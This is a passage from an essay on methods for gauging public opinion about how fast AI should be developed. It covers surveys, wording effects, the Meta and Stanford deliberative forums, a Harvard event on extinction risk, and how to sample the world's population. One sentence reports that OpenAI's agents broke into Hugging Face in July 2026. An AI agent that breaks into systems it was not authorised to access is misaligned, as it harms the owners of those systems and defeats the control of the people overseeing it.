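Suppose that, over thousands of such choices, each extra year before launch lowers the chance that people choose a package by 2 percentage points, each extra percentage point of risk lowers it by 6, and each extra year before medicines reach poor countries lowers it by half a point. Package B then gains 12 points for its lower risk but loses 6 for the longer wait and 5 for the late medicines, so it would win narrowly. Dividing 6 by 2 shows that people would, on average, wait three years to lower the risk by one percentage point. In the illustration in which a successful launch ends natural death, the longest wait that a one-point reduction can justify for people now alive is about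 a year and a half. Respondents don't have to calculate how long they would wait for a given reduction in risk, or even be aware that they have such a limit.

### Australians and the price of safety

One survey, conducted in 2025 by Noetel and colleagues, asked 933 Australians directly what delays and risks they would accept in developing AI (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for an end to climate change and 20 more years of life.

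These answers are far more cautious than concern for one's own lifespan would suggest. In the illustration above, lowering the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent would justify a wait of about six years, but a ten-year wait would cause about 240 million more deaths than it prevented. Bostrom's simplest model would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent for 20 more years of life, but half of these Australians rejected a risk of 1 per cent.

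Respondents may care about future generations or doubt the benefits. The question about delay, as Noetel describes it, included the gain in safety but none of the benefits people would have to wait for. Support for delay might fall if the question included the lives that could be lost because of it. The question about 1 per cent included large benefits, so it is better evidence of caution.

The survey also gives some support to Häggström's suspicion that most people would reject such a gamble. Only half of the respondents rejected it, but his version offered a thousand extra years of life instead of 20. The respondents also all live in a rich country with good health care. Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble, so the survey can't replace one in Malawi or Bangladesh.

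### Wording and order

Small changes in a poll question can change the result. In American polls in 2023, YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the version of the question. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51 per cent support. Mentioning the disagreement can't explain the whole difference, because YouGov still found 60 per cent support in a version that included an opposing view. But supporters clearly outnumbered opponents in every version, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable.

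Other polls gave opposite results. A Monmouth University poll in January 2023 found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 per cent expected more harm than good. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48 per cent expected more good and 31 per cent more harm. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, and Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile robots. Public opinion could also have changed in three months, though probably not by that much.

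Answers about extinction risk also depend on the time frame in the question. When YouGov asked whether AI would cause human extinction, without giving a time frame, 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities found that 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, and 9 per cent in the next ten. Such figures are hard to interpret in a debate about pace unless the time frame is given too.

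Some respondents may have misread a question in the Future of Life Institute's poll. The institute asked whether the possible extinction of humanity was a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, and about 23 per cent called it a bad reason. Some of them may have found the argument weak, but others probably meant that extinction would be bad.

Pollsters can fix much of this. They can test questions in interviews to find misunderstandings, give different wordings to random groups, randomise the order of options and publish all the results. Zhang and Dafoe asked three groups whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, and the wording made no measurable difference. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people chose the first proposal 56 per cent of the time, but this did not favour either aim because the order was random and every feature appeared equally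 often in both positions.

### Saying yes to everything

Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially if it sounds sensible. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked 2,050 Americans whether they agreed that "AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". Adequate protection is hard to oppose, and the statement mentions no downside to regulation.

Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll rated several approaches to AI separately. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73 per cent, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe by 64 per cent. At least 37 per cent must have supported both, although developers cannot proceed slowly and stop at the same time. Those people may have meant that either would be better than the present race, which is a reasonable view, but a government can't use it to choose between the two.

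Respondents' tendency to say yes can also inflate support for speed. In Bryson Gillette's polling, 39 per cent of those who knew least about what AI can already do supported unrestricted development when they rated it separately. Only 23 per cent of the same group chose normal business development or the fastest possible development when they had to pick one position on superhuman AI. The two questions differ in wording, but one would expect this gap from people who say yes to most things.

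This habit of saying yes would also distort comparisons between countries in a worldwide poll. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between two proposals and to rate each one from 1 to 7. Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint, and Chinese respondents rated everything higher than people elsewhere, probably because they use such scales differently. Forced choices largely remove the problem, because nobody can say yes to both proposals. But they also hide the people who dislike both, so a good survey would offer "neither" in some questions.

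### One in a hundred and one in ten thousand

Trade-off questions are useful only if people respond to the size of a risk, and most people have little practice with very small risks. Of Noetel's respondents, 94 per cent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A person who flew every week for 60 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. But only half ruled out a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is a hundred times that total. If everyone answered both questions, more than four in ten wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying but did not rule out a far greater risk.

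The respondents may have had a good reason, since the question about 1 per cent offered an end to climate change and longer lives in return. People can also want AI to be as safe as flying without knowing how safe flying is. If they take "aviation standards" to mean roughly "very safe", it would be wrong to read their answer as a demand for a risk of 1 in 30 million.

A pollster could test whether people take in the numbers by asking one random group to accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, for the same benefit. If equal shares refused, they would probably be reacting to the word "catastrophe". The Australians did respond to the length of the delay, since fewer supported 50 years than ten. But a majority still supported the longer delay, and the reduction in risk was the same for both.

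Small risks are easier to grasp when shown as a page of 10,000 dots with one in red, rather than as 0.01 per cent, or when compared with a familiar danger, such as a healthy young adult's risk of dying within a year. These aids are most likely to work for large differences, but the case for a year's delay can depend on less than one percentage point of risk, and people are unlikely to answer carefully about such a small difference in a short survey. A choice experiment could vary the amounts over a wider range and estimate the point at which the average person no longer prefers to wait, provided that people notice the amounts.

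### Sponsors with a stake

The Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside its open letter against superintelligence. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did" (as quoted by the Future of Life Institute). The poll surveyed 2,000 Americans, so it does not measure opinion in other countries.

Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both benefits and risks. It also said that, according to many researchers, AI could advance from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks, a claim more likely to alarm than to reassure. The sponsor had the most freedom in presenting the results. The 64 per cent figure combines people who want a ban with people who want proof, and a company that wanted to show support for AI could just as truthfully have announced that only 30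 per cent of Americans would ban superhuman AI permanently. Noetel also uses his survey to argue for regulation, and an AI company would have an even larger interest in the result of a poll it commissioned.

A poll's sponsor can commit in advance to how it will conduct and report the poll. Lundgren and Tallberg registered their main hypotheses and published the whole questionnaire. For a poll on the pace of AI development, supporters and opponents of a slowdown could also write the questions together and agree which figure to headline before anyone sees the data. Each side would then have a chance to remove the other's loaded phrases, though neither would be neutral.

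### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people have no view on the pace of AI until a pollster asks. Rethink Priorities worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up to be helpful and might not repeat a week later. Some respondents do not read the question. Lundgren and Tallberg checked for this with a question that looked like it was about news sources but told people to tick only radio and TikTok. About 39 per cent failed, including more than half of those in India. The failures seem to have made the measured preferences look weaker without reversing them, because preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

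Ignorance does not seem to explain the support for caution. In the same experiment, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety over innovation about as much as the rest did. In the American poll, 72 per cent of those who knew most about AI's abilities wanted superhuman AI developed only once it was safe, or never, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. The well-informed group was also older and better educated than average, so knowledge may not explain the difference.

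Opinions may still change quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky, unpredictable or personally harmful prefer safety more strongly, so an accident could raise support for a slowdown and a new cancer drug could lower it. All these surveys took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before the leading companies began to argue publicly about pacing.

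Pollsters can test how firm an opinion is by offering "don't know" as an answer, asking how sure people are, and asking the same people again a few weeks later. They can also present an objection and see who changes sides. These methods can expose weak opinions, but they do little to help people form stronger ones. In an interview of a few minutes, someone new to the subject can't question an expert or hear how a delay would affect a person with cancer.

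## What changes when people deliberate before answering

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the deliberative poll in the 1990s to estimate what a population would think about an issue if everyone could consider it under good conditions. His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has since run more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

### How a deliberative poll works

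In October 2023 Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of it.

The polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 5,500 were interested in joining the discussions. The organisers invited nearly 4,000 of these, and 1,545 came. They asked the other 1,500, the control group, to answer the same survey twice without deliberating, and 1,108 did.

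The participants then received briefing material, vetted by an advisory committee, on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups, ideally of 8 to 15 people, on a platform that uses software instead of a human moderator. The software keeps a queue of speakers, cuts each turn off after 45 seconds and privately prompts quiet members to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has hardly discussed. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform in detail.

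Each group also wrote questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Participants alternated between group discussions and expert sessions over the weekend, then answered the survey again.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. These are the average ratings, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support):

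| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, participants | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 |
| Brazil, control group | 5.75 | 5.85 | +0.09 |
| *Brazil, difference* | | | *−1.15* |
| United States, participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 |
| United States, control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |
| *United States, difference* | | | *−0.60* |

Participants' support for the proposal fell by about one point in both countries. But Americans who had not deliberated also liked it less in the second survey, so deliberation accounts for only about 60 per cent of the American change. (Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.) A poll on the pace of AI would need a control group, because an accident or an impressive new model could change everybody's opinion between the two surveys.

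Meeting online is much cheaper than flying people to a hotel, and it may not change the result much. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with one, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Online participants miss the meals and coffee breaks where people get to know one another, and some have no quiet room or reliable connection.

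Members of a citizens' assembly have more freedom than participants in a deliberative poll because they write their own recommendations, but a deliberative poll is easier to check. An assembly's recommendations do not exist until it finishes, so nobody can ask members or a control group about them beforehand. Members also need one another's votes, so some may accept a text they would not have chosen in private.

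### What the Meta forums found

Meta's first forum, in December 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality, especially in "members-only" spaces. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part (Meta gives the number as 6,488). The sample represented the world's social media users, with the main exception of China, so the forum was close to a global poll.

*Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports the largest changes among 56 proposals. Support rose from 59 to 71 per cent for giving platform owners access to video from private spaces, and from 67 to 78 per cent for making the creators of spaces with repeated bullying take a course in moderation. Support for harsher penalties rose less, from 39 to 43 per cent for removing such spaces and from 38 to 45 per cent for banning their creators from making more. These figures compare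 participants only with their own earlier answers, so some of the increase might have happened without the forum.

The 2023 forum on chatbots provides a stricter test because its organisers published the changes relative to control groups. In Brazil and the United States, the largest change was a fall in support for secretly using past conversations. In Spain, support for using past conversations if people know about it and can delete them rose by 0.99 points. In Germany, support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country rose by 1.01 points, but slightly more than half of that came from a fall in the control group's rating.

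Most opinions hardly changed. The organisers compared 36 proposals in each of four countries and found a statistically significant effect in 30 of the 144 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about seven. Opinion did not change significantly in any country on whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers. At the end, 65 per cent of Brazilians were in favour, compared with 32 per cent of Germans. The Stanford lab argues that an unchanged opinion is also a finding, since people kept it after hearing the arguments against it. Each country's participants deliberated separately, so the forum did not test whether Brazilians and Germans would have moved closer together if they had talked to one another.

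In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. There were 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and a control group of 1,033, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants considered nineteen proposals and preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers, report which tasks they have completed and ask for clarification before producing anything, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab. Participants became less likely to agree that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more likely to agree that agents make people more creative.

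None of these forums asked how fast companies should develop AI. They dealt with how products should behave, as did a November 2025 forum on which six companies, including Microsoft and Meta, worked with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the forum's 503 participants in the United States and India were wary of agents handling medical or financial matters, but more open to it if users had to approve each action. People can imagine being annoyed by a chatbot, and a company can reverse a bad decision about one, but nobody has experience of superintelligence, and a wrong decision about when to launch it might be irreversible. The forums are therefore good evidence that people in many countries can work through a long list of trade-offs, but weaker evidence that they could decide on the pace of AI development in the same amount of time.

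A South Korean deliberative poll in 2017 asked whether the country should resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, a choice more like pausing AI development. The organisers surveyed participants before they received information, after they had studied the arguments, and again after a three-day discussion. A poll on AI could also survey people at each stage to measure how much the reading changed their minds and how much the discussion did.

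Simulating the participants with AI does not yet seem to work, though it would be cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 AI agents from the first answers of real South Korean participants and had them debate in groups of six. The agents did not reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

### An evening at Harvard

Little research on deliberation deals with catastrophe, but one study measured opinion before and after a public event on the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.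 The audience asked questions at the end.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of respondents gave the same answer before and after the event. The median rose from the range around 50 per cent to the range around 70, which makes the change look larger than it was because the ranges are wide and the median can only move by whole ranges.

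People who knew little about the subject changed most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row represents two people who changed their minds, so it is almost no evidence about experts. The other rows fit the simple explanation that an argument has most effect on people who have not heard it before. Those people might have moved just as far in the other direction if a sceptic had given the talk.

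The audience was also not typical. About 180 people chose to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and only 89 could be matched across both surveys. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no control group, and some people may have raised their answers to please the speaker, although they answered anonymously. The study shows that an hour with a persuasive advocate can change estimates of P, the catastrophe probability, but not what a random sample would conclude after hearing both sides.

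### Briefing people when the experts disagree

Organisers of the chatbot forums could describe the facts without much controversy and let participants weigh them. But a briefing on the pace of AI would have to cover P, which experts estimate at anywhere from near zero to near certainty. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use as a comparison, 1,321 AI researchers answered a nearly identical question. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, but their average was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers.

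The simplest briefing would give participants one estimate of the risk, but the choice of estimate could decide the result. Suppose companies can launch superintelligence now or wait five years, during which researchers halve the risk. In the earlier illustration, where a successful launch ends natural death and a failed one kills everyone, nearly 4 per cent of the people now alive would die during the wait. Waiting then saves more of them only if P, the chance that a launch now would fail, is above about 7 per cent. An organiser could defend using either the median or the average from the same survey of researchers, but a participant who cares only about people now alive should want to launch if given the median and wait if given the average.

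Giving participants a range is more honest, but they may not know how to interpret it. If they heard that estimates run from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent, some would conclude that nobody knows anything. Others would settle on 50 per cent, which is ten times the researchers' median. Giving equal time to one expert from each extreme could have the same effect. Showing the distribution of estimates would be better, for example with a hundred dots for a hundred researchers, about half of them at 5 per cent or below. Participants should also know that AI researchers are not neutral. Kestin and Soares note that technical knowledge might make them see more dangers, while people who have chosen a career in AI may be inclined to see fewer.

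Experts' risk estimates also depend on whether they assume governments will intervene. The 2023 survey left this open. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which they acknowledge may have raised the answers. An expert might put the risk at 5 per cent because she expects governments to slow development, but think it would be 15 per cent if they did not. If participants hear only the 5 per cent, they may decide that slowing down is unnecessary. The briefing therefore needs two estimates from each expert, one for full speed and one for the proposed delay.

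Conditional questions avoid having to choose a number. They ask what people would want *if* the risk were 1 per cent, 5 per cent and so on. Here is how such results might look for the five-year wait, with invented answers:

| If companies launch now, the risk is | If they wait five years, it is | Participants who would wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 65% |
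| 20% | 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 85% |

In this example, a majority would wait if P is above about 2 per cent. An expert who believes P is 0.5 per cent and one who believes it is 50 per cent can both use the table, but they will draw opposite conclusions. The participants have said how much risk they would accept, which is a question about values, and left the experts to debate its size.

Some people won't accept the premise of a conditional question. A participant who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone may choose to wait in every row, because she does not believe the risk could be 0.1 per cent. The first number people see can also influence how they judge the later ones, so different groups should start with different rows. The table also assumes that waiting five years would halve the risk. To find out what people would do if waiting removed only a tenth of it, the organisers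 would need a second table, which would tire participants. Finally, a government that wanted a yes or no would get a threshold, and people would still have to argue about P.

The best design would probably combine these approaches. Organisers would show the distribution of expert estimates in the briefing, ask conditional questions, and separately ask participants for their own estimate of P. Asking these questions before and after the deliberation would let them explain any change. Suppose support for waiting rises by ten points. If only people's estimates of P went up, the experts persuaded them that AI is more dangerous, but if only their conditional answers changed, the discussion altered what they were willing to risk. At Harvard, only estimates, confidence and general priorities were measured, so nobody knows whether the audience would have accepted a longer delay afterwards.

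### How much people learn

In 2022, forum participants answered about ten percentage points more of the factual questions correctly after deliberating. In 2023, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or invent false information, rose by 7 to 21 points, depending on the country. But in every country, fewer than half could pick an accurate description of how chatbots work at the end of the weekend, even though the briefing contained the answer. In Brazil, the share fell from 38 to 37 per cent.

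Questions about the pace of AI development require more understanding than questions about chatbots and privacy, which people can answer reasonably without knowing how chatbots work. A participant who confuses a delay before superintelligence is built with a pause between building and deploying it may support a policy that conflicts with her own values. Organisers could test for such misunderstandings during the event, explain again where necessary, and report separately the answers of participants who understood the choice.

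### Group polarisation

People who already agree often become more extreme when they talk to one another, an effect researchers call group polarisation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned of this in 2002. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI only once it is proven safe, or never, so most American discussion groups would begin with a majority for caution. They might end up supporting a permanent ban because most members already favoured caution, even if the arguments did not justify one.

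Organisers of deliberative polls guard against one-sided discussion by assigning people to groups at random, giving everyone both sides of the argument and asking for no group decision. If 64 per cent of the population leans one way, only about one in 90 random groups of ten will have no dissenter, and a typical group will have three or four. Random assignment offers less protection when nearly everyone in a country agrees.

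The evidence on whether deliberation polarises people is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers that split about evenly between finding more polarisation and finding less. It also examines Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums. In the control groups, opinions generally moved closer together when people answered the survey a second time. Among people who had deliberated, opinions moved closer on some questions and further apart on others.

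Goyal and colleagues argue that it also matters whether deliberation changes the order of participants, ranked by their support for each proposal. If discussion merely made everyone more extreme, that order would stay the same. They found that it changed more among those who had deliberated than in the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023. Some supporters developed doubts and some sceptics became more supportive, as one would expect if people were listening to arguments. But tired participants who answered the second survey carelessly would also change the order, so this does not prove that participants reasoned well.

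A third event offers some evidence on whether giving reasons helps to change people's views. In 2021, 617 people connected with 38 American higher-education institutions discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to classify 6,232 of their statements. Groups in which speakers expressed more support for a proposal later moved further towards it, and the connection was stronger when speakers gave reasons. Introducing new information made no comparable difference. The researchers did not vary what people said, so they cannot be sure that the statements caused the change. Several members of the team helped to develop the Stanford platform, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

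### Dominant speakers

Confident or well-educated people can take over a discussion, particularly on a technical subject. The speaking queue and the 45-second limit make this harder, and 78 per cent of participants in the 2022 forum said members of their group took part fairly equally. But equal speaking time does not give people equal influence. A software engineer may need only one turn to convince a group that the danger from AI is exaggerated, or that it is real.

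In the 2021 event, participants who did not speak on a topic also tended to move towards the side their group had supported, though slightly less than those who spoke. This would be a serious problem if there were only one group, but across a hundred random groups, one persuasive engineer affects about one per cent of participants, and groups that happen to include an optimist balance those that include a pessimist. A citizens' assembly has less protection because its members eventually all meet together, so a gifted speaker can reach everyone.

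### Who sets the agenda

Organisers can influence a deliberation without saying anything false. In 2024 Meta's forum asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which assumes that they should. Meta later wrote that the results broadly suggest public support for "a vision for personalized AI" and connected this with its plans for "personal superintelligence". The participants had said something narrower, that they wanted personalised agents as long as users understood and controlled what the agents were doing.

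A question about pace could have similar assumptions built in. "How should governments slow frontier AI?" implies that they should, while "How can the world get the benefits of AI sooner?" implies the opposite. Vetting the briefing for accuracy would not solve this, because every statement in it could be true. Asking participants whether the material was balanced would not solve it either. More than 80 per cent said it was in 2022, but people new to a subject can't easily notice a missing argument. As with an ordinary poll, it would be safer to let both camps write the questions, and participants could also add their own options.

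The forums on generative AI also left people with a better opinion of AI. In 2023 the share who thought it has a positive impact rose by four to nine points in all four countries, and in 2024 it rose considerably in several. Perhaps the participants had lost some unfounded fears, or had enjoyed a weekend with a new technology, since many tried chatbots for the first time. At Harvard, by contrast, an event about extinction left people more worried. Both changes could happen with honest organisers, but they suggest that people may favour speed after a weekend on what AI can do for them and delay after a weekend on what could go wrong. A deliberation on pace therefore has to give comparable time to each.

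### Whether the new opinions last

The forums' second survey followed the final session, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience on the same evening, so the answers show what people thought when the arguments were fresh. Some participants may return to their old opinions once they are back among friends and news feeds that have not changed.

A third survey after six months would show how many do, provided that the control group answers it too. It would not be hard to organise, since the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has already arranged calls with participants from forums as far back as 2022 to tell them what Meta did with the results, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

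If the new opinions did fade, Fishkin could reply that a deliberative poll is meant to discover what people would think under good conditions, which end when the event does, and that forgetting an argument does not refute it. This reply is convincing if people return to their old view because they forgot why they left it, but less so if they return because they have since heard a good argument that the briefing omitted. The third survey should therefore include a question about why people changed their minds again.

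## How to draw a sample of the world's population

A thousand people can represent humanity only if organisers choose them well. No list of the world's 8.3 billion people exists to sample from, and many people organisers would want to include have no internet connection, no time to spare or a government that dislikes such exercises. In 2021 a group of civil society organisations still tried to draw a global sample, of 100 people, to discuss climate change.

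### What "representative" means

A "representative" sample can mean one in which everyone had an equal chance of selection, one that resembles the population in traits such as age and sex, or one that covers the main viewpoints on the subject. A very large random sample would have all three qualities if nobody refused. But most samples are small and many people refuse, so organisers have to give up some of one quality to get more of another.

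Suppose half the adults in a country have a university degree. The organisers of an assembly invite 1,000 graduates and 1,000 other adults at random, and 100 of the graduates and 20 of the others accept. A 20-member assembly with the same share of graduates as the country needs ten people from each group, so each graduate who accepted has a one-in-ten chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a one-in-two chance. If all 120 volunteers had the same chance, about 17 of the 20 members would be graduates.

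Covering every viewpoint can also make a group less like the population. Old and seriously ill people have the most to lose from a delay in developing AI. Only about 1 per cent of the world's adults die in a given year, so a random assembly of 100 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing nobody who would die during a one-year delay. Reserving ten seats for people with terminal illnesses would ensure that the assembly heard their case, but it would also give them 10 per cent of the votes, about ten times their share of the population.

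### Size and the margin of error

In a simple random sample, everybody has the same chance of selection and each choice is independent of the others. A sample of 100 in proportion to population would contain about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. Luck alone will make its answers differ somewhat from humanity's. If exactly half of humanity wanted to slow AI down, 95 out of 100 random samples of *n* people would give a figure that differed from 50 per cent by no more than

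1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

This is the margin of error. The size of the population hardly affects it, so 1,000 people give as good an estimate for the world as for Portugal. The table also shows what happens to a country with 0.5 per cent of humanity, or about 41 million people, roughly the population of Canada:

| People in the sample | Margin of error (points) | Expected number from the country | Chance that it has nobody |
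|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 400 | ±4.9 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 50 | almost 0 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying probabilities. If a country has 0.5 per cent of the world's population, each randomly chosen person has a 99.5 per cent chance of coming from somewhere else. The chance that a sample of 100 includes nobody from that country is therefore 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61 per cent. A sample of 1,000 almost always includes someone from the country, but on average it includes only five people, which is too few to show what the country's public thinks.

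A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so if an assembly of that size votes 58 to 42 to delay superintelligence, most of humanity might still vote against delay after the same deliberation. The true margin of error is probably wider, because members who have talked to one another for weeks no longer answer independently.

### Places, groups and weights

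Pollsters draw a sample from a list or map called a sampling frame, and people missing from it cannot be chosen. Where no list of people exists, pollsters can use a map. They draw places at random, giving each a chance in proportion to its population, and then draw the same number of people in each chosen place. A town of 20,000 is ten times as likely to be chosen as a village of 2,000, but each resident of a chosen town is a tenth as likely to be picked as each resident of a chosen village, so everyone's overall chance is the same.

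Interviewing ten people in each of 100 places is much cheaper than travelling to 1,000 places. The disadvantage of this clustering is that neighbours tend to think alike, so the tenth interview in a village adds less than the first. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of people per place and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 interviews are worth about 526 and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.3 points. The same formula applies to discussion groups. If 100 assembly members deliberate in groups of five and ρ rises to 0.2, the margin is about 13 points instead of ten.

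Stratification means dividing the population into groups in advance, for example by region, and drawing a fixed number of people from each. It usually improves precision a little. Suppose half of humanity lives in countries where 80 per cent would wait for safer AI and the other half in countries where 40 per cent would. Stratifying a sample of 1,000 by type of country reduces the margin of error from 3.0 to 2.8 percentage points. The greater benefit is that no region can be left out by chance, but pollsters have to know how many people live in each.

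Pollsters who want to know what people in small countries think can oversample those countries and then give each respondent there less weight in the world total. This can be very expensive. A poll of 100 people in each of 195 countries would need 19,500 interviews, but its figure for the world would be only about as precise as that of a random sample of 1,450, because the 200 respondents in India and China would have more than a third of the total weight. Similarly, if Lundgren and Tallberg's seven national samples were weighted by population, their 14,239 respondents would give an estimate about as precise as that of a random sample of 6,300.

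Weighting helps a poll more than an assembly. A pollster can count one respondent's answer twice and another's as half, but members of an assembly would be unlikely to accept one person's vote counting four times as much as another's. Weighting also cannot supply the arguments that people missing from the assembly would have made.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis was the first citizens' assembly with members from around the world. Civil society organisations set it up without a mandate from any government or international body. They asked the members how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way".

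In the summer of 2021 a computer drew 100 points on the globe for the Global Assembly, using a NASA database of population density. *The Core Assembly*, a page by the organisers, says that the data and code are public. The draw included a cap to stop populous countries from getting too many places. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, the official evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), reports that the points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India, five in the United States and four in Indonesia. Singapore, with 0.07 per cent of humanity, got a seat, but Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, each with more than 1 per cent, did not. Nor did Haiti, the Bahamas or any Pacific island, all of which are especially exposed to climate change.

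Near each point the organisers then looked for a community host, a local organisation such as a community centre or a library. Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, a circle almost as large as England. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the method as random door knocking and approaching people in the street. The hosts found 675 candidates altogether. A second lottery then picked one person for each point, in a combination that matched the world's population on several traits:

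| | World (target) | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school, or left before age 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Think climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Do not think so | 33.1% | 32% |

The match is very good, apart from a small surplus of highly educated people. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, adds that 70 per cent of the members earned ten dollars a day or less.

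Between October and December the members spent 68 hours online, mostly in groups of four to six from nearby time zones. They wrote a "People's Declaration", presented a first version at the UN climate conference in Glasgow (COP26) and approved the final text by majority vote in December. Two of the 100 members dropped out, one after the opening session and the other at the end of October, according to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*.

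The hosts were a large part of why so few members dropped out. They provided microphones and internet access, explained the material, found interpreters and paid each member's fee of 600 dollars. One gave vitamins to a member who was worn out from late sessions and early shifts. Another bought a member a new outfit for the first session.

The members spoke at least 13 languages, with English as their common language, and 64 per cent needed an interpreter. The organisers raised 972,535 dollars, mainly from charitable foundations, against a target of 1.2 million, according to their own summary, Global Assembly (2022). That is nearly 10,000 dollars per member, although some of the money went to open local events and an arts programme. The organisers hope to repeat the lottery one day with 1,000 points, which would cost about 10 million dollars at the same rate per member.

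### What the evaluators found

Curato chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was among its founding partners, so the evaluation is not fully independent. It is still frank about the weaknesses. It draws on surveys, transcripts, the evaluators' own observation and 48 interviews. The evaluators chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so the interviews may make the difficulties look more common than they were.

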